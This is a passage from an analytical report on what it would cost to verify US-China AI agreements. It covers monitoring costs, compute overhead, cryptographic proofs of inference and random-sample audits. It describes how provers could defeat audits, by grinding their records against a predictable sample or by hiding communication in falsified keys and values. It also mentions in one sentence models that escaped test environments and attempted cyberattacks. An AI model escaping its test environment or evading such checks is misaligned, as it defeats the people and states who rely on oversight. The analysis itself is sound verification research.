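| Five agreements, $190 million to $660 million a year (1990 forecast, including some compliance costs) | US defence savings, $9.2 billion a year | 2% to 7% |
| INF monitoring, $38 million a year | US savings from giving up the missiles, $219 million to $1.1 billion a year | 3% to 17% |
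| INF monitoring, $490 million in total | Destroying the American missiles, $128 million | 383% |

The United States spent nearly four times as much on monitoring the INF treaty as on destroying its own 846 missiles.

All of these figures leave out the cost of intelligence. Both superpowers relied heavily on satellites to check their treaties, and during the Cold War they treated this as free, because they would have launched the satellites anyway. The Congressional Budget Office cites unofficial estimates of around $1.5 billion for a single imaging satellite. Krass calculates that if the main American satellite and signals agencies spent a tenth of their budgets on arms control, that would be about $1 billion a year, roughly as much as all the inspections and other cooperative measures together. He notes that the inspection agency's budget also left out the pay of most of its military staff,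 because the armed forces already paid them.

### Why the low percentages do not transfer to computing

An inspector who visits a reactor counts fuel and checks seals and cameras, which takes about as long whether the reactor has run at full or half power. Spending on safeguards rises with the number of facilities and the amount of nuclear material, but not with each megawatt-hour generated, which is a large part of why the share is so low. Nearly all of this spending belongs in the fixed term F of the verification budget formula.

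Re-execution and cryptographic proofs cost more as training runs grow. In the earlier example, a $500 million training run had $15 million of fixed verification costs and $25 million for re-executing a twentieth of the work. If the next run costs $1.5 billion, the inspectors and sensors may still cost $15 million, so their share drops from 3% to 1%. Re-executing a twentieth of the larger run costs $75 million, which is still 5%. That share falls only if the verifier checks a smaller fraction of the work or finds a cheaper way to check it.

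Applying the safeguards percentage to AI would therefore give a misleadingly small budget. For Grok 4's $490 million training run, 0.11% is about $540,000. That would pay for re-executing roughly a thousandth of the run and leave nothing for reproducible software, inspectors or a secure place to do the work. The closest precedent for re-execution is probably CORRTEX, because its cost rose with the amount of activity. The United States was willing to pay for it, at least on paper, though many seismologists thought it added little.

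The past figures also show only what states were charged, which may be far less than they would have been willing to pay. Nobody asked the IAEA's members whether they would accept safeguards at 1% or 5% of electricity revenue. Their frozen budgets do show that states can resist paying more even when the cost is tiny compared with the industry being checked. But some 180 governments set those budgets, and most of them have little to fear from the countries where inspectors spend most of their time. Their decisions are therefore weak evidence of what two rivals that fear each other would pay for mutual inspections.

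The United States and the Soviet Union were closer to that situation, and their willingness to pay fell quickly as they became less afraid. In the 1990s, American government auditors criticised the Pentagon for adding about $3 million to the cost of inspections under the treaty on conventional forces in Europe by flying inspectors on military aircraft. Krass remarks that nobody would have quibbled over that sum in 1988, when Europe was still full of weapons.

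## What decides how much overhead a state or developer would accept?

How much overhead a state or developer will accept to verify an AI agreement depends heavily on what it expects to happen without the agreement, as was the case with arms inspections at the end of the Cold War.

### The basic comparison

A party does better with a verified agreement than without one if

V − O − L > A

The most overhead (O) a state or developer would accept is V − L − A, where V is the agreement's value to that party, L is the loss it expects from leaked secrets, and A is the value of its best alternative. No published proposal uses this formula. It is a simplification, and the values in the examples are invented unless they come with a source.

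V depends on how confident a party is that its rival will comply. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. But when an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance whether the United States would consider a pause if the risks became intolerable, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* quotes him as an example of the "assurance dilemma", the problem of knowing whether an adversary will keep its word. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, says restraint depends on each side being confident enough that the other is constrained.

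Suppose state A values mutual restraint at $30 billion, expects to lose $50 billion if it alone holds back, and counts an unrestricted race as zero. If A is 60% confident that state B will comply, the agreement is worth 0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 50 = −$2 billion, and A would refuse it even if verification were free. At 90% confidence the agreement is worth $22 billion, and at 99%, $29.2 billion. Leaving leaks aside, A would pay up to $22 billion for an agreement with checks that make it 90% confident, and at most another $7.2 billion to raise that to 99%.

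If A's leaders come to believe that a race would cost them $40 billion, the most they would pay at 90% confidence rises from $22 billion to $62 billion, even though neither the technology nor the rival has changed. Raising confidence to 100% instead would have added only $8 billion.

A developer weighs overhead differently from its government. It gets only a small part of the benefit if an agreement prevents a war or a catastrophe, so it might not volunteer for even 2% overhead. But its best alternative depends on the law. If its government closes every data centre that inspectors can't check, the developer must choose between overhead and closure, and it may accept far more than 2%.

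Some developers' views of the race also seem to be changing. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) note that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all called for slower frontier development, after unreleased models escaped their test environments and attempted cyberattacks. Calling for a slowdown requires little of them, so it is weak evidence of how much overhead they would accept.

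### An unrestricted race or idle data centres

A 10% overhead is simply a loss for a developer that would otherwise race freely. On a training run the size of Grok 4's, it comes to $49 million, which competitors outside the agreement would not pay.

A state or developer may accept more overhead if the alternative is switching the chips off. In *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), David (in Somerville), who writes as a non-expert, points out that the technical tools aren't ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would allow the data centres to run again.

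Consider a one-gigawatt data centre that cost $38 billion, the Epoch AI figure given earlier. Assume that it lasts five years and that electricity costs $60 per megawatt-hour. Its yearly costs are then:

$38 billion ÷ 5 = $7.6 billion for the building and chips

1,000 MW × 8,760 hours × $60 ≈ $0.53 billion for electricity

Suppose that running models for users brings in just enough to cover both, or about $8.1 billion a year. If verification imposed a tenfold overhead on this work, the data centre would deliver a tenth as much and, at unchanged prices, earn $0.81 billion a year. That would still cover the electricity, so the owner would be better off running the data centre than leaving it idle until the overhead reached about fifteenfold. Staff and maintenance costs would lower that limit, and higher prices for scarce computing would raise it.

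The same $0.81 billion is far less than the building and chips cost, so nobody would build another data centre on those terms. Tenfold overhead could be tolerable for data centres that already exist when an agreement begins, while engineers work on methods with lower overhead. It is much less plausible as a permanent condition for the industry.

The comparison with idle data centres also applies only to a state that would actually shut them down. If A expects both sides to resume racing when talks fail, A's alternative is racing, and a 10% overhead looks large again. Policy discussion in Washington seems closer to this second case. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* quotes Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, as proposing "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities" alongside constraints on China. Brookings objects that even this proposal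 treats the two governments' AI dialogue like an arms control negotiation.

Public opinion might make racing less attractive to politicians. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October AP-NORC poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. People who want slower development may still object if their own AI services become ten times more expensive.

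A state can also make its rival's alternative to an agreement worse. Salib and Goldstein argue that China will not accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. This threat lowers China's A in the formula, so China would accept more overhead. But the United States might also need more checking, because a state that signs under pressure has more reason to cheat.

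### How much time an overhead costs

Developers care about when they can train a model of a given size as well as what it costs. Suppose that the compute available for training grows by a factor g each year, and that verification multiplies the compute needed for any piece of work by m. For a 10% overhead, m is 1.1. A developer has to wait until its compute has grown by a factor of m, so

delay = ln m ÷ ln g years

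where ln is the natural logarithm. If compute grows fourfold each year, a 10% overhead costs about 25 days and a factor of two costs six months.

This delay doesn't accumulate. With a constant 10% overhead, the developer is 25 days behind where it would otherwise have been, both this year and next. If it let a single three-month run last 10% longer, that run would finish only nine days late, but the chips would then be late for the next job, and the delay across all its work would still be 25 days.

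Requiring a developer to produce a cryptographic proof of every step of training would amount to a ban on large training runs, because m could be as high as 500,000. Without more chips, a three-month run would take 125,000 years. Waiting for enough chips would take about nine and a half years according to the formula, but only if compute kept growing fourfold each year. Proving a run the size of Grok 4's, at the same price per operation, would cost $245 trillion, about twice the yearly output of the world economy.

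Fourfold growth is a round number, and estimates of the current rate differ. Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026) takes its figure from Stanford's 2025 AI Index, and that rate is equivalent to growing 5.3 times a year. Chips are accumulating more slowly. Luke Emberson finds in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total global AI computing capacity has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022. Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

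| Growth per year | What is growing | Delay from 10% overhead | Delay from a factor of 2 | Delay from a factor of 500,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.3 times | Training compute of notable models (Space War) | 21 days | 5 months | 7.9 years |
| 4 times | Round figure | 25 days | 6 months | 9.5 years |
| 3.3 times | Total AI computing capacity (Emberson) | 29 days | 7 months | 11.0 years |
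| 2.5 times | New AI computing capacity (You) | 38 days | 9 months | 14.3 years |

The same overhead delays a developer longer when growth is slower, because the extra chips take longer to arrive. Training compute can grow faster than the supply of chips while developers devote a rising share of their chips to single runs, but that share can't rise forever. The lower rows of the table may therefore be a better guide to the next few years. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, urges developers to publish how much compute they use to train each model, which could narrow the range. An agreement that capped training compute would require them to report this figure to the verifier anyway.

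Better algorithms shorten the delay from overhead because they let a developer reach the same capability with less compute. If algorithms and chips together improved training efficiency tenfold each year, 10% overhead would delay a developer by only 15 days.

For work that serves users, the relevant rate is the growth of inference capacity. Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew by that factor, compared with 2.6 times for raw compute. At that pace, a tenfold overhead would return supply to its level 18 months earlier. Users would still notice, because many now depend on services that barely existed then.

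A government might also want the delay. The Center for American Progress, an American think tank, says efforts to control AI need time more than anything else, including chips, energy and capital. A government that agrees would count a six-month delay as part of the agreement's value V. But using half of the world's AI chips for checking would be a wasteful way to get that delay, because a lower limit on training could produce it and leave those chips free for medical research or other uses the agreement allows.

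### Equal percentages and unequal burdens

If both sides lose the same percentage of their compute to verification, their relative positions change little. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. A 10% overhead on both would leave the ratio at about seven to one. If both countries' compute grows at the same rate, the overhead delays both by the same number of days. Like a developer, a state should therefore accept more overhead when its rival bears it too.

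The same percentage overhead can still delay the two sides by different amounts of time. If compute grows fourfold a year in one country and two and a half times in the other, an overhead that doubles the compute both need delays the first by six months and the second by nine.

The percentages themselves may also differ. The best reproducible software now adds less than 5% overhead, but a widely used program added 34% in 2025. At fourfold growth, those overheads mean delays of 13 and 77 days. If one side's software worked well only on chips that the other side couldn't buy, a seemingly neutral rule would delay the other side by an extra two months. Sharing the software would remove much of this difference. DeepSeek has also built its own efficient reproducible software, so the gap between American and Chinese developers may already be small.

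Leaks are harder to equalise, because the side that is ahead has more to lose. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al.) treats the conflict between transparency and security as the central political problem for some agreements. The delay formula can put leaks and overhead on the same scale. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If a verification method had a one in ten chance of giving away everything behind that lead, the expected loss would be 18 days. At fourfold growth, that is equivalent to a 7% overhead for the United States alone. The United States would therefore be better off with a method that added 5% more overhead but removed the risk.

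The size of a leak is a poor guide to the damage it does. At one kilobit per second, a model with a trillion eight-bit weights would take about 250 years to leak, but ten pages describing a new training method would take about four minutes. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss verification based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and conclude that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research and testing. The cheapest of these approaches might not be one that both governments could accept.

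States and companies outside the agreement have no verification overhead. If an outsider is T years behind and both sides' compute grows by a factor of g each year, the outsider catches up once the members' overhead factor exceeds g^T. At fourfold annual growth, an overhead factor of two uses up a six-month lead, while a two-year lead would survive any factor below 16. Scher and colleagues expect that if only the United States and China held back, the next closest developer would catch up in a couple of years. A 10% overhead would use up only 25 days of that time. The agreement's limits matter far more, because members that stop training will lose their lead however small the overhead is. Scher and colleagues therefore propose export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and sanctions where necessary, for countries that stay outside.

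### Unmonitored chips limit what checking can achieve

Verification can also reach a point where spending more adds very little. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal, would initially allow monitored data centres to run models but not train them, and its checks are meant to make illicit training there as slow as possible. But those checks do not cover unmonitored chips. Plan A's optimistic estimate leaves 0.1% of the world's compute unmonitored, while *Introducing Plan A*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts the missing share of existing chips at 1.5%.

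If a share u of the world's compute is unmonitored and checks slow illicit training on the rest by a factor k, the compute effectively available for illicit training is

u + (1 − u) ÷ k

as a share of the world's total. This is a worst case, because it assumes that one cheater could use all of it together.

| Slowdown on monitored chips | Available if 0.1% is unmonitored | Available if 1.5% is unmonitored |
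| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 times | 10% | 11% |
| 100 times | 1.1% | 2.5% |
| 1,000 times | 0.20% | 1.6% |
| 10,000 times | 0.11% | 1.5% |
| Training impossible | 0.10% | 1.5% |

If 0.1% of chips are unmonitored, slowing training on the monitored chips a thousandfold leaves the two groups contributing equally to a cheater's total. Making training on the monitored chips impossible would then only halve that total, which at fourfold annual growth would delay the cheater by another six months. If 1.5% are unmonitored, the contributions are equal at a slowdown of about 67 times. Once the contributions are equal, a state would do better to spend its next dollar looking for missing chips.

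The slowdown at which monitored and unmonitored chips would contribute equally also differs between countries, because a government can cheat only with chips it can reach. If the whole unmonitored 0.1% of the world's compute were in China, which has about 10% of the total, that slowdown would be about 100 times. If it were all in the United States, which has 72%, the slowdown would be about 720 times. China would therefore have reason to ask for stricter checks on American data centres than the United States needed on Chinese ones, although the calculation leaves out data centres that companies own or rent abroad.

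### A training cap, an inference-only rule and a full halt

Under a training cap, developers still compete below the cap, so even a modest overhead matters to them, though its effect on timing is limited. In the earlier example, the cap was 10²⁷ FLOP, twice the compute of Grok 4's run. At fourfold annual growth, a developer at Grok 4's level would reach the cap in six months without verification, or about 25 days later with a 10% overhead. After that, the overhead would still cost the developer money but would no longer delay larger runs, because the agreement forbids them.

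A much lower cap on training compute would reduce the dollar cost of verification. Scher and colleagues propose prohibiting training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requiring approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. At Grok 4's cost per operation, the largest permitted run would cost about $1 million. Doubling that would hardly matter to a large company, but proving the entire computation at a thousand times its original cost would still require about $1 billion.

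An inference-only rule lets data centres run approved models but not train new ones. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, explains that such a rule could support a coordinated global pause on training, and that limits on training are arguably harder to verify but would let some training continue. States and developers may accept high overhead from an inference-only rule, at least for a while, if their data centres would otherwise sit idle.

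Lui warns against putting most technical and political effort into this kind of rule. The comparison V − O − L > A also supports this caution. If engineers finish only the tools for verifying inference, a state that insists on some training will have no verified agreement it can accept, and its best alternative may be to race.

A full halt, with the data centres shut, needs the least computing to verify, because inspectors and satellites can detect whether a large building is drawing power and nobody has to prove what its chips are calculating. The main loss is the use of the chips, so better verification is most valuable in this case.

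But a halt makes unmonitored chips more dangerous. A secret project with 100,000 chips may give a state little advantage while rivals can train openly with millions. If everyone else has stopped, it could be the only project making progress. At the speed implied by Epoch AI's figures for Grok 4, 100,000 H100 chips could repeat that model's training in about 15 weeks and would pass Scher and colleagues' limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about five hours.

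Scher and colleagues would therefore ban anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. At the same speed, 16 chips would take about three and a half years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Enforcing a limit this low would mean searching for clusters that fit in a single room. Most of the cost would be for inspectors and intelligence work, and very little for computing.

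## What does a cryptographic proof of AI computation cost today?

If an agreement lets data centres keep running, a verifier may want proof of what the chips are calculating, and the price of that proof depends on the proving multiple, r. When a chip runs a model, it multiplies and adds numbers and discards nearly all the intermediate results. To prove the same run, the prover has to keep those results and turn every operation into equations that hold only if the arithmetic was right. It then does cryptographic work on the equations so that the verifier can check a short proof instead of the whole calculation. *NANOZK* (Wang, 2026) reports that one pass through GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, takes over 100 million multiplications, which the standard method turns into billions of equations.

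The equations are also a poor fit for AI models, because they can express only addition and multiplication of whole numbers, while models use fractions and functions such as exponentials. Wang's system rounds the input to such a function, looks up the answer in a precomputed table, and proves that the lookup was correct. Manufacturers design AI chips to multiply short, imprecise numbers very quickly, but a proof needs exact arithmetic, often on longer numbers, so it uses the chips less efficiently. Reproducing a chip's rounding exactly takes still more equations, so most systems instead prove a whole-number version of the model.

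### Multiples of half a million and more

The multiple of 500,000 used earlier for training is an estimate attributed to Baker and colleagues. Nobody has tested it on a frontier model, so it is best read as an order of magnitude. The six layers of verification they propose rely on other methods, so their approach could work even if the multiple for proofs of training stayed this high.

An informal test from the public discussion of Plan A gave an even higher multiple for running a model. Proving that a committed model had produced one output token (a word or part of a word) took over a million times as long as the original computation. The test reproduced the chip's arithmetic exactly and hid the model's weights but not its design.

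It also used tiny models and short inputs, which probably made the multiple higher than it would be for a large model, because some of the work of producing a proof doesn't shrink with the model. Wang's system took about 6.2 seconds to prove a layer whether it was 64 or 768 numbers wide. The wider layer has about 144 times as many weights and takes proportionally more work to run, so the multiple for the narrow one could be more than a hundred times higher.

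### FlashProve and a model with 400 billion parameters

In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, open-source software for proving which model produced a reply. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built it with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare (Pogorelec, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, 2026). Most of the intended uses are commercial, such as catching a service that quietly substitutes a cheaper model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) also suggests the proofs could help regulators check compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

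The test model was Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. Proving its computation took 70 to 95 times as much chip time as running it. Preparing a commitment to the weights took about 39 minutes, and one commitment covers about 16 million requests. A single H100 chip with 24 ordinary processor cores then proved about 110 tokens a second. The proof for a 1,024-token request was about 19 megabytes, and checking it took 17 seconds and required neither an AI chip nor access to the weights.

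Maverick's design helps keep the multiple this low. Many of its layers contain 128 alternative blocks, called experts, but each token passes through only one of them, plus a shared block. FlashProve does cryptographic work only for the experts that ran, so the work grows with the 17 billion parameters active for each token rather than all 400 billion. It also proves that the model picked the right expert, without revealing which one.

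Proving requests in batches also reduces the time per request. One request takes about 58 seconds, but a batch of 24 takes about 223 seconds, or a little over nine seconds each. If the prover handled requests one at a time, the multiple would be about 450. Larger batches add little. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that a batch of 64 reaches only 123 tokens a second and warns that it runs unreliably on chips with 80 gigabytes of memory.

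### Which tokens a proof covers

The 110 tokens a second include the user's prompt. Each proof in the main test checked only the first output token after the prompt, according to *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (孙, 2026), a Chinese account of the technical report. The chip therefore checked 24 output tokens in 223 seconds, or about one every nine seconds.

In another test, checking every token of the reply took no measurably longer. The chip checked 39.1 reply tokens a second, which works out at about 360 per request. The extra checks add almost no time because a single pass over a finished text gives the model's preferred next token at every position, and the prover can compare all of these with the reply at once.

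Checking a single output token is inefficient because the proof must also cover the preceding text, on which the token depends. With a full window of 1,024 tokens, proving one output token takes about 74,000 times (72 × 1,024) a single token's normal share of chip time. A verifier would do better to ask for proofs of whole replies.

### The ordinary run behind the multiple

The technical report compares FlashProve with only part of a normal model run, whereas news reports compare it with the full run. According to 孙, the researchers ran Maverick on eight H100s with vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, and timed only *prefill*, the stage in which a model reads the whole prompt in parallel before it starts to write. Per chip, proving a batch of 24 requests took 72 times as long as prefill for the same requests, or 94 times as long at vLLM's highest tested load, where it ran more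 efficiently.

That is a fair comparison for the main test, in which the model wrote only one token. It probably overstates the multiple for ordinary conversations, because models write replies one token at a time, which takes more chip time per token than reading does. Suppose writing a token takes ten times as much chip time as reading one. The ordinary run for a window with 360 reply tokens would then take about four times as long as prefill alone, and the multiple would drop from 72 to about 17.

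A faster baseline would instead raise the multiple. At a multiple of 94, the figures imply that vLLM read about 10,000 tokens a second on each chip. Each token takes roughly 34 billion operations, two for every active parameter, so the chips ran at about 18% of their peak speed for the 8-bit numbers that vLLM used. If a provider's own software reached 35%, the top of the range that Denain and Wu assume for training, the multiple would be about 190.

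The multiple for the same proof could therefore range from under 20 to nearly 200, depending on what the provider would otherwise have done with its chips. About 80 is a reasonable middle value, but an agreement that specified a multiple would also have to specify the baseline.

### What a provider would have to change

FlashProve can handle at most 1,024 tokens of prompt and reply together, or perhaps 750 English words, which is too short for most work with long documents or computer code. Newer systems may raise that limit. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* describes early results from Attestable, a start-up that announced $20 million in funding in August 2026. Attestable reports a window of 16,000 tokens on one H100. Its system uses whole numbers for matrix multiplication, and the company says that both this restriction and the window size are temporary.

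The number format could cause more trouble. The researchers converted a public version of Maverick with 4-bit weights to whole-number arithmetic. A service that runs the model in another format can round differently and occasionally choose a different word, so an honest reply could fail the check. The provider could avoid this by serving the whole-number version to everyone, which might not hurt quality much. Wang found that replacing exponentials and similar functions with lookup tables made no measurable difference to how well three models predicted text, although the largest had only 1.1 billion parameters.

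FlashProve's main test also confirmed only that the output token was the model's top-scoring choice. Commercial services usually pick among several likely tokens with some randomness. To prove that choice, the prover would have to commit to the random numbers in advance or show that it had drawn them honestly.

A low multiple is of little use if the software accepts false proofs. In other proof systems, programmers have sometimes left out an equation, and a dishonest prover could exploit the gap unnoticed. Anthropic tried to rule this out with Lean, a language for mathematical proofs that a computer can check. One of FlashProve's two verifiers is written in Lean, and it agreed with the faster one on every test proof. But Anthropic doesn't promise that its paper, its Lean protocol and its working code all describe the same system, and Pogorelec notes that someone has to read the Lean statements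 by hand to find out. Rival parties to an agreement would probably each want their own experts to do this, and the experts' pay would add to the fixed costs, F.

### Other systems and the rate of improvement

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that the only earlier proof of Maverick, by a system called VerInf, took 14.3 hours to produce for 1,000 tokens. VerInf's proof was 93.6 gigabytes, about 5,000 times the size of FlashProve's, and took 17.7 hours to check. VerInf's test ran on a DGX Spark, a small desktop computer, which explains much of the difference in proving time but not the difference in size. Size matters a great deal to a verifier who has to store the proofs.

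*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) also proves every generated token of a reply. The model first generates the reply normally, and DeepProve then proves that the finished text is what the model would have produced, which takes less computation than proving each generation step. It proved about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, a more recent Google model, and checking took 1 to 3.7 seconds. Spreading the work over several machines raised the speed to 1,855 tokens a minute, or about 31 a second. FlashProve reached 39 reply tokens a second on a single chip with a far larger model.

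Proofs for GPT-2 have become much faster in the past few years, though the reported times don't all cover the same task. According to Wang, a 2024 system needed about an hour and a 2025 system less than 25 seconds, but Gailly and colleagues say the 2025 system was a partial implementation for a single token. Wang's own system took 8.6 minutes on one processor, mostly for preparation that later requests can reuse. Wang also credits a 2024 system called zkLLM with proving the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model in 15 minutes, but Gailly and colleagues say zkLLM covers only particular components of inference.

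| Computation | Time or speed of proving | Multiple of the ordinary computation | Figure from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training in general | – | about 500,000 (estimate) | attributed to Baker and colleagues |
| One output token, tiny models, exact chip arithmetic | – | over 1,000,000 | informal test |
| GPT-2, one pass on one processor | 8.6 minutes | – | Wang |
| GPT-2, all reply tokens | 2.9 tokens a second | – | Gailly and colleagues |
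| Gemma 3, all reply tokens | 1.4 tokens a second | – | Gailly and colleagues |
| Llama 4 Maverick, 1,000 tokens on a DGX Spark | 14.3 hours | – | Constantin |
| Llama 4 Maverick, 1,024-token windows on one H100 | 110 tokens a second | 72 to 94 | 孙 |

Converting a proving speed into a multiple also requires the time the same hardware takes to run the same model without a proof. The model size, the arithmetic and the baseline all changed along with the proof system, so the fall from a million to about 80 doesn't measure progress.

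### The bill for proving everything

Proving small amounts of AI computation is already affordable. At $2 per chip-hour, roughly the price Epoch AI used in its estimate for Grok 4, FlashProve's speed implies a cost of half a cent per 1,024-token request, or about $5 per million tokens. Processing the same million input tokens without a proof would cost five to seven cents.

Checking proofs costs the verifier less than producing them costs the prover. A billion tokens would need about a million proofs, which would take up 18 terabytes and cost about $5,000 to produce. Checking one proof takes about 21 seconds on a single processor thread, so a machine with 24 threads could check them all in ten days if each thread worked on its own proof.

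If a proof costs 80 times as much as the inference it covers, however, proving all of $1 billion of inference would cost $80 billion. Proving all of Anthropic's inference in 2025 would have cost $216 billion, more than five times the company's annualized spending on all compute in late 2026.

A data centre could instead prove its own work, but its chips would then spend 80 hours on proofs for every hour they spent serving users. At unchanged prices, the yearly income of the one-gigawatt data centre in the earlier example would drop from $8.1 billion to $100 million, which is less than a fifth of its electricity bill.

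For training, the estimate of 500,000 puts the cost of proving all of a billion-dollar run at $500 trillion.

### Whether the lower multiple could carry over to training

Nobody has published a measurement of the overhead of proving a full training step of a frontier model. Research on proofs for AI has focused on inference and on light forms of fine-tuning, in which a developer adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged.

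There is some reason to hope that the multiple for training could come much closer to 80 than to 500,000. In a training step, the model processes a batch of text, and the software works backwards through the same layers to calculate how each weight should change. The whole step takes about three times as many operations as processing the text alone. If the proof also took three times as much computation, the multiple would stay the same.

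The weights change at every training step, so the prover would need a new commitment each time, but this would probably add little computation. A step that occupies 10,000 chips for ten seconds uses about 28 chip-hours, and a 39-minute commitment on one chip would add about 2% to that. Training also stores other values for each weight, which would add more, though perhaps not much compared with a multiple of 80.

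The arithmetic is a bigger obstacle. The corrections to the weights can be tiny, so developers usually calculate them in formats that can represent both very large and very small numbers. A model trained with whole numbers instead might perform less well. If the developer trained in the usual format and proved a whole-number version afterwards, the two would diverge over thousands of steps, and the proof would be for a run that never took place. Proving the chip's actual arithmetic would solve this, but the multiple was over a million in the informal test that did so.

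Until someone proves a full training step at this scale and measures the time, the cost of proving a billion-dollar run could plausibly be anything from $80 billion to $500 trillion. Even $80 billion is too expensive, so a developer could prove only a sample of the run. If it spent $50 million on proofs, or 5% of the run's cost, it could prove one part in 1,600 of the work at the low end of that range and one part in ten million at the high end.

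## How far does checking a random sample cut the cost?

Proving even one part in ten million of a training run may be enough to deter cheating. If a cheater has to falsify many parts of a record to gain anything, and can't predict which parts the verifier will pick, each falsified part adds to the risk of being caught.

### The arithmetic of a random sample

Suppose that a prover sets aside a share b of its compute for proofs. With a proving multiple of r, the share of items that it can prove is

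s = b ÷ r

An item could be a token, a whole reply or a training step. If the verifier picks each item with probability s, one false item escapes with probability 1 − s, and k false items all escape with probability (1 − s)^k. The verifier therefore catches at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − s)^k

If the verifier checks a random fraction s of items, a cheater can expect to get about 1/s false items through before one is checked. The chance of detection is 63% after 1/s false items and reaches 95% after three times as many.

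| Proving multiple | False items before an expected catch, if b = 0.1% | If b = 1% | If b = 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000,000 | 1 billion | 100 million | 20 million |
| 500,000 | 500 million | 50 million | 10 million |
| 80 | 80,000 | 8,000 | 1,600 |

If a share f of the items is false and the verifier checks n items at random, it misses all the false ones with probability (1 − f)^n. Most of the saving comes from the fact that this probability doesn't depend on the total number of items, so a run ten times as long needs no more checks to expose the same percentage of false work. However, 1% of a longer run is more computing. For Grok 4 it would be 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times the limit that Scher and colleagues propose for a whole training run. A verifier that wants to catch a fixed amount of hidden computing therefore has to check more items as runs grow.

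*SciCheck* (2026) tested the formula on training runs in which a forger had skipped part of the work. The verifier re-ran ten randomly chosen segments of each run. With 10% of the segments fabricated, the formula predicts that at most 35% of the runs should pass, and 31% to 49% did. With 30% fabricated, it predicts at most 3%, and 2% to 4% passed. With 50% fabricated, it predicts at most 0.1%, and none passed. In 21 of the 22 runs that passed, the sample contained no fabricated segments, and in the other it included a segment that the forger had only partly fabricated. The forger did somewhat better than predicted at 10%, apparently because of luck in which segments were drawn.

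### Fixing the record before drawing the sample

The formula holds only if the prover has fixed its records before anyone knows which items the verifier will check. Otherwise the prover could do those items honestly and falsify the rest. *ReplayAudit* (2026), a method for checking fine-tuning done by an outside company, requires the company to publish a fingerprint of every training step before anyone draws the random numbers that select the steps to check.

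The random numbers also have to come from outside the prover's control. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) describes how a prover can cheat if software calculates the sample from the prover's own fingerprints. The prover fabricates a record, checks which parts would be sampled, and changes the record until the sample misses the fabricated parts. With GPT-2, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. At that speed, a fabrication with a one in a million chance of escaping each sample would succeed after about three and a half hours on average.

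A public randomness beacon prevents this. It is a network of computers that jointly issue a new random value every few seconds. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) uses the value issued two rounds after the prover registers its commitment. The prover must also agree on a name for the record beforehand, so it can't register many versions and reveal only the one with the most favorable sample.

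A prover might also refuse to answer a challenge that would expose cheating, perhaps blaming a failed disk. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore treat a missing answer as a violation and don't allow another draw.

### A billion false tokens

The strongest claim for sampling at very high multiples comes from the public discussion of Plan A. The person who ran the informal test described earlier, which found a multiple of over a million, pointed out that a data centre could still prove one token in a billion by setting aside 0.1% of its compute. A dishonest operator could then expect to get about a billion false tokens past the verifier. The worry under Plan A is that an operator would use such tokens to pass training updates between racks of chips, disguised as ordinary replies. The tester considered this tolerable because a billion tokens is only a few gigabytes, but warned that people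 with far more expertise had reached the opposite conclusion.

A contributor to Plan A agreed at first. They had assumed that the prover would need to prove every token as the model wrote it, and had overlooked random challenges afterwards. After speaking to specialists in zero-knowledge proofs, they objected that a proof of one token also has to cover its context, the text before it. With an average context of 10,000 tokens, the multiple would rise from a million to ten billion, and the same budget would cover one token in ten trillion. The contributor added that solutions were apparently on the way.

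The author replied that a proof doesn't have to start from the beginning of the text. As a model writes, it stores intermediate results, called keys and values, for each token and uses them to choose the next token. If the prover publishes fingerprints of these results, each token can be proved separately. The proof only has to show that the model, given the stored keys and values, produced the right new token and the right new keys and values.

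While writing this reply, the author found a mistake in the original estimate. A cheater can falsify the keys and values as well as the token, and the keys and values hold far more data. The author estimated that they take up 30 kilobytes per token for Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, which is about ten thousand times the size of the token itself. A billion false steps could therefore carry tens of terabytes of hidden communication rather than a few gigabytes. The author still thought this wasn't too bad.
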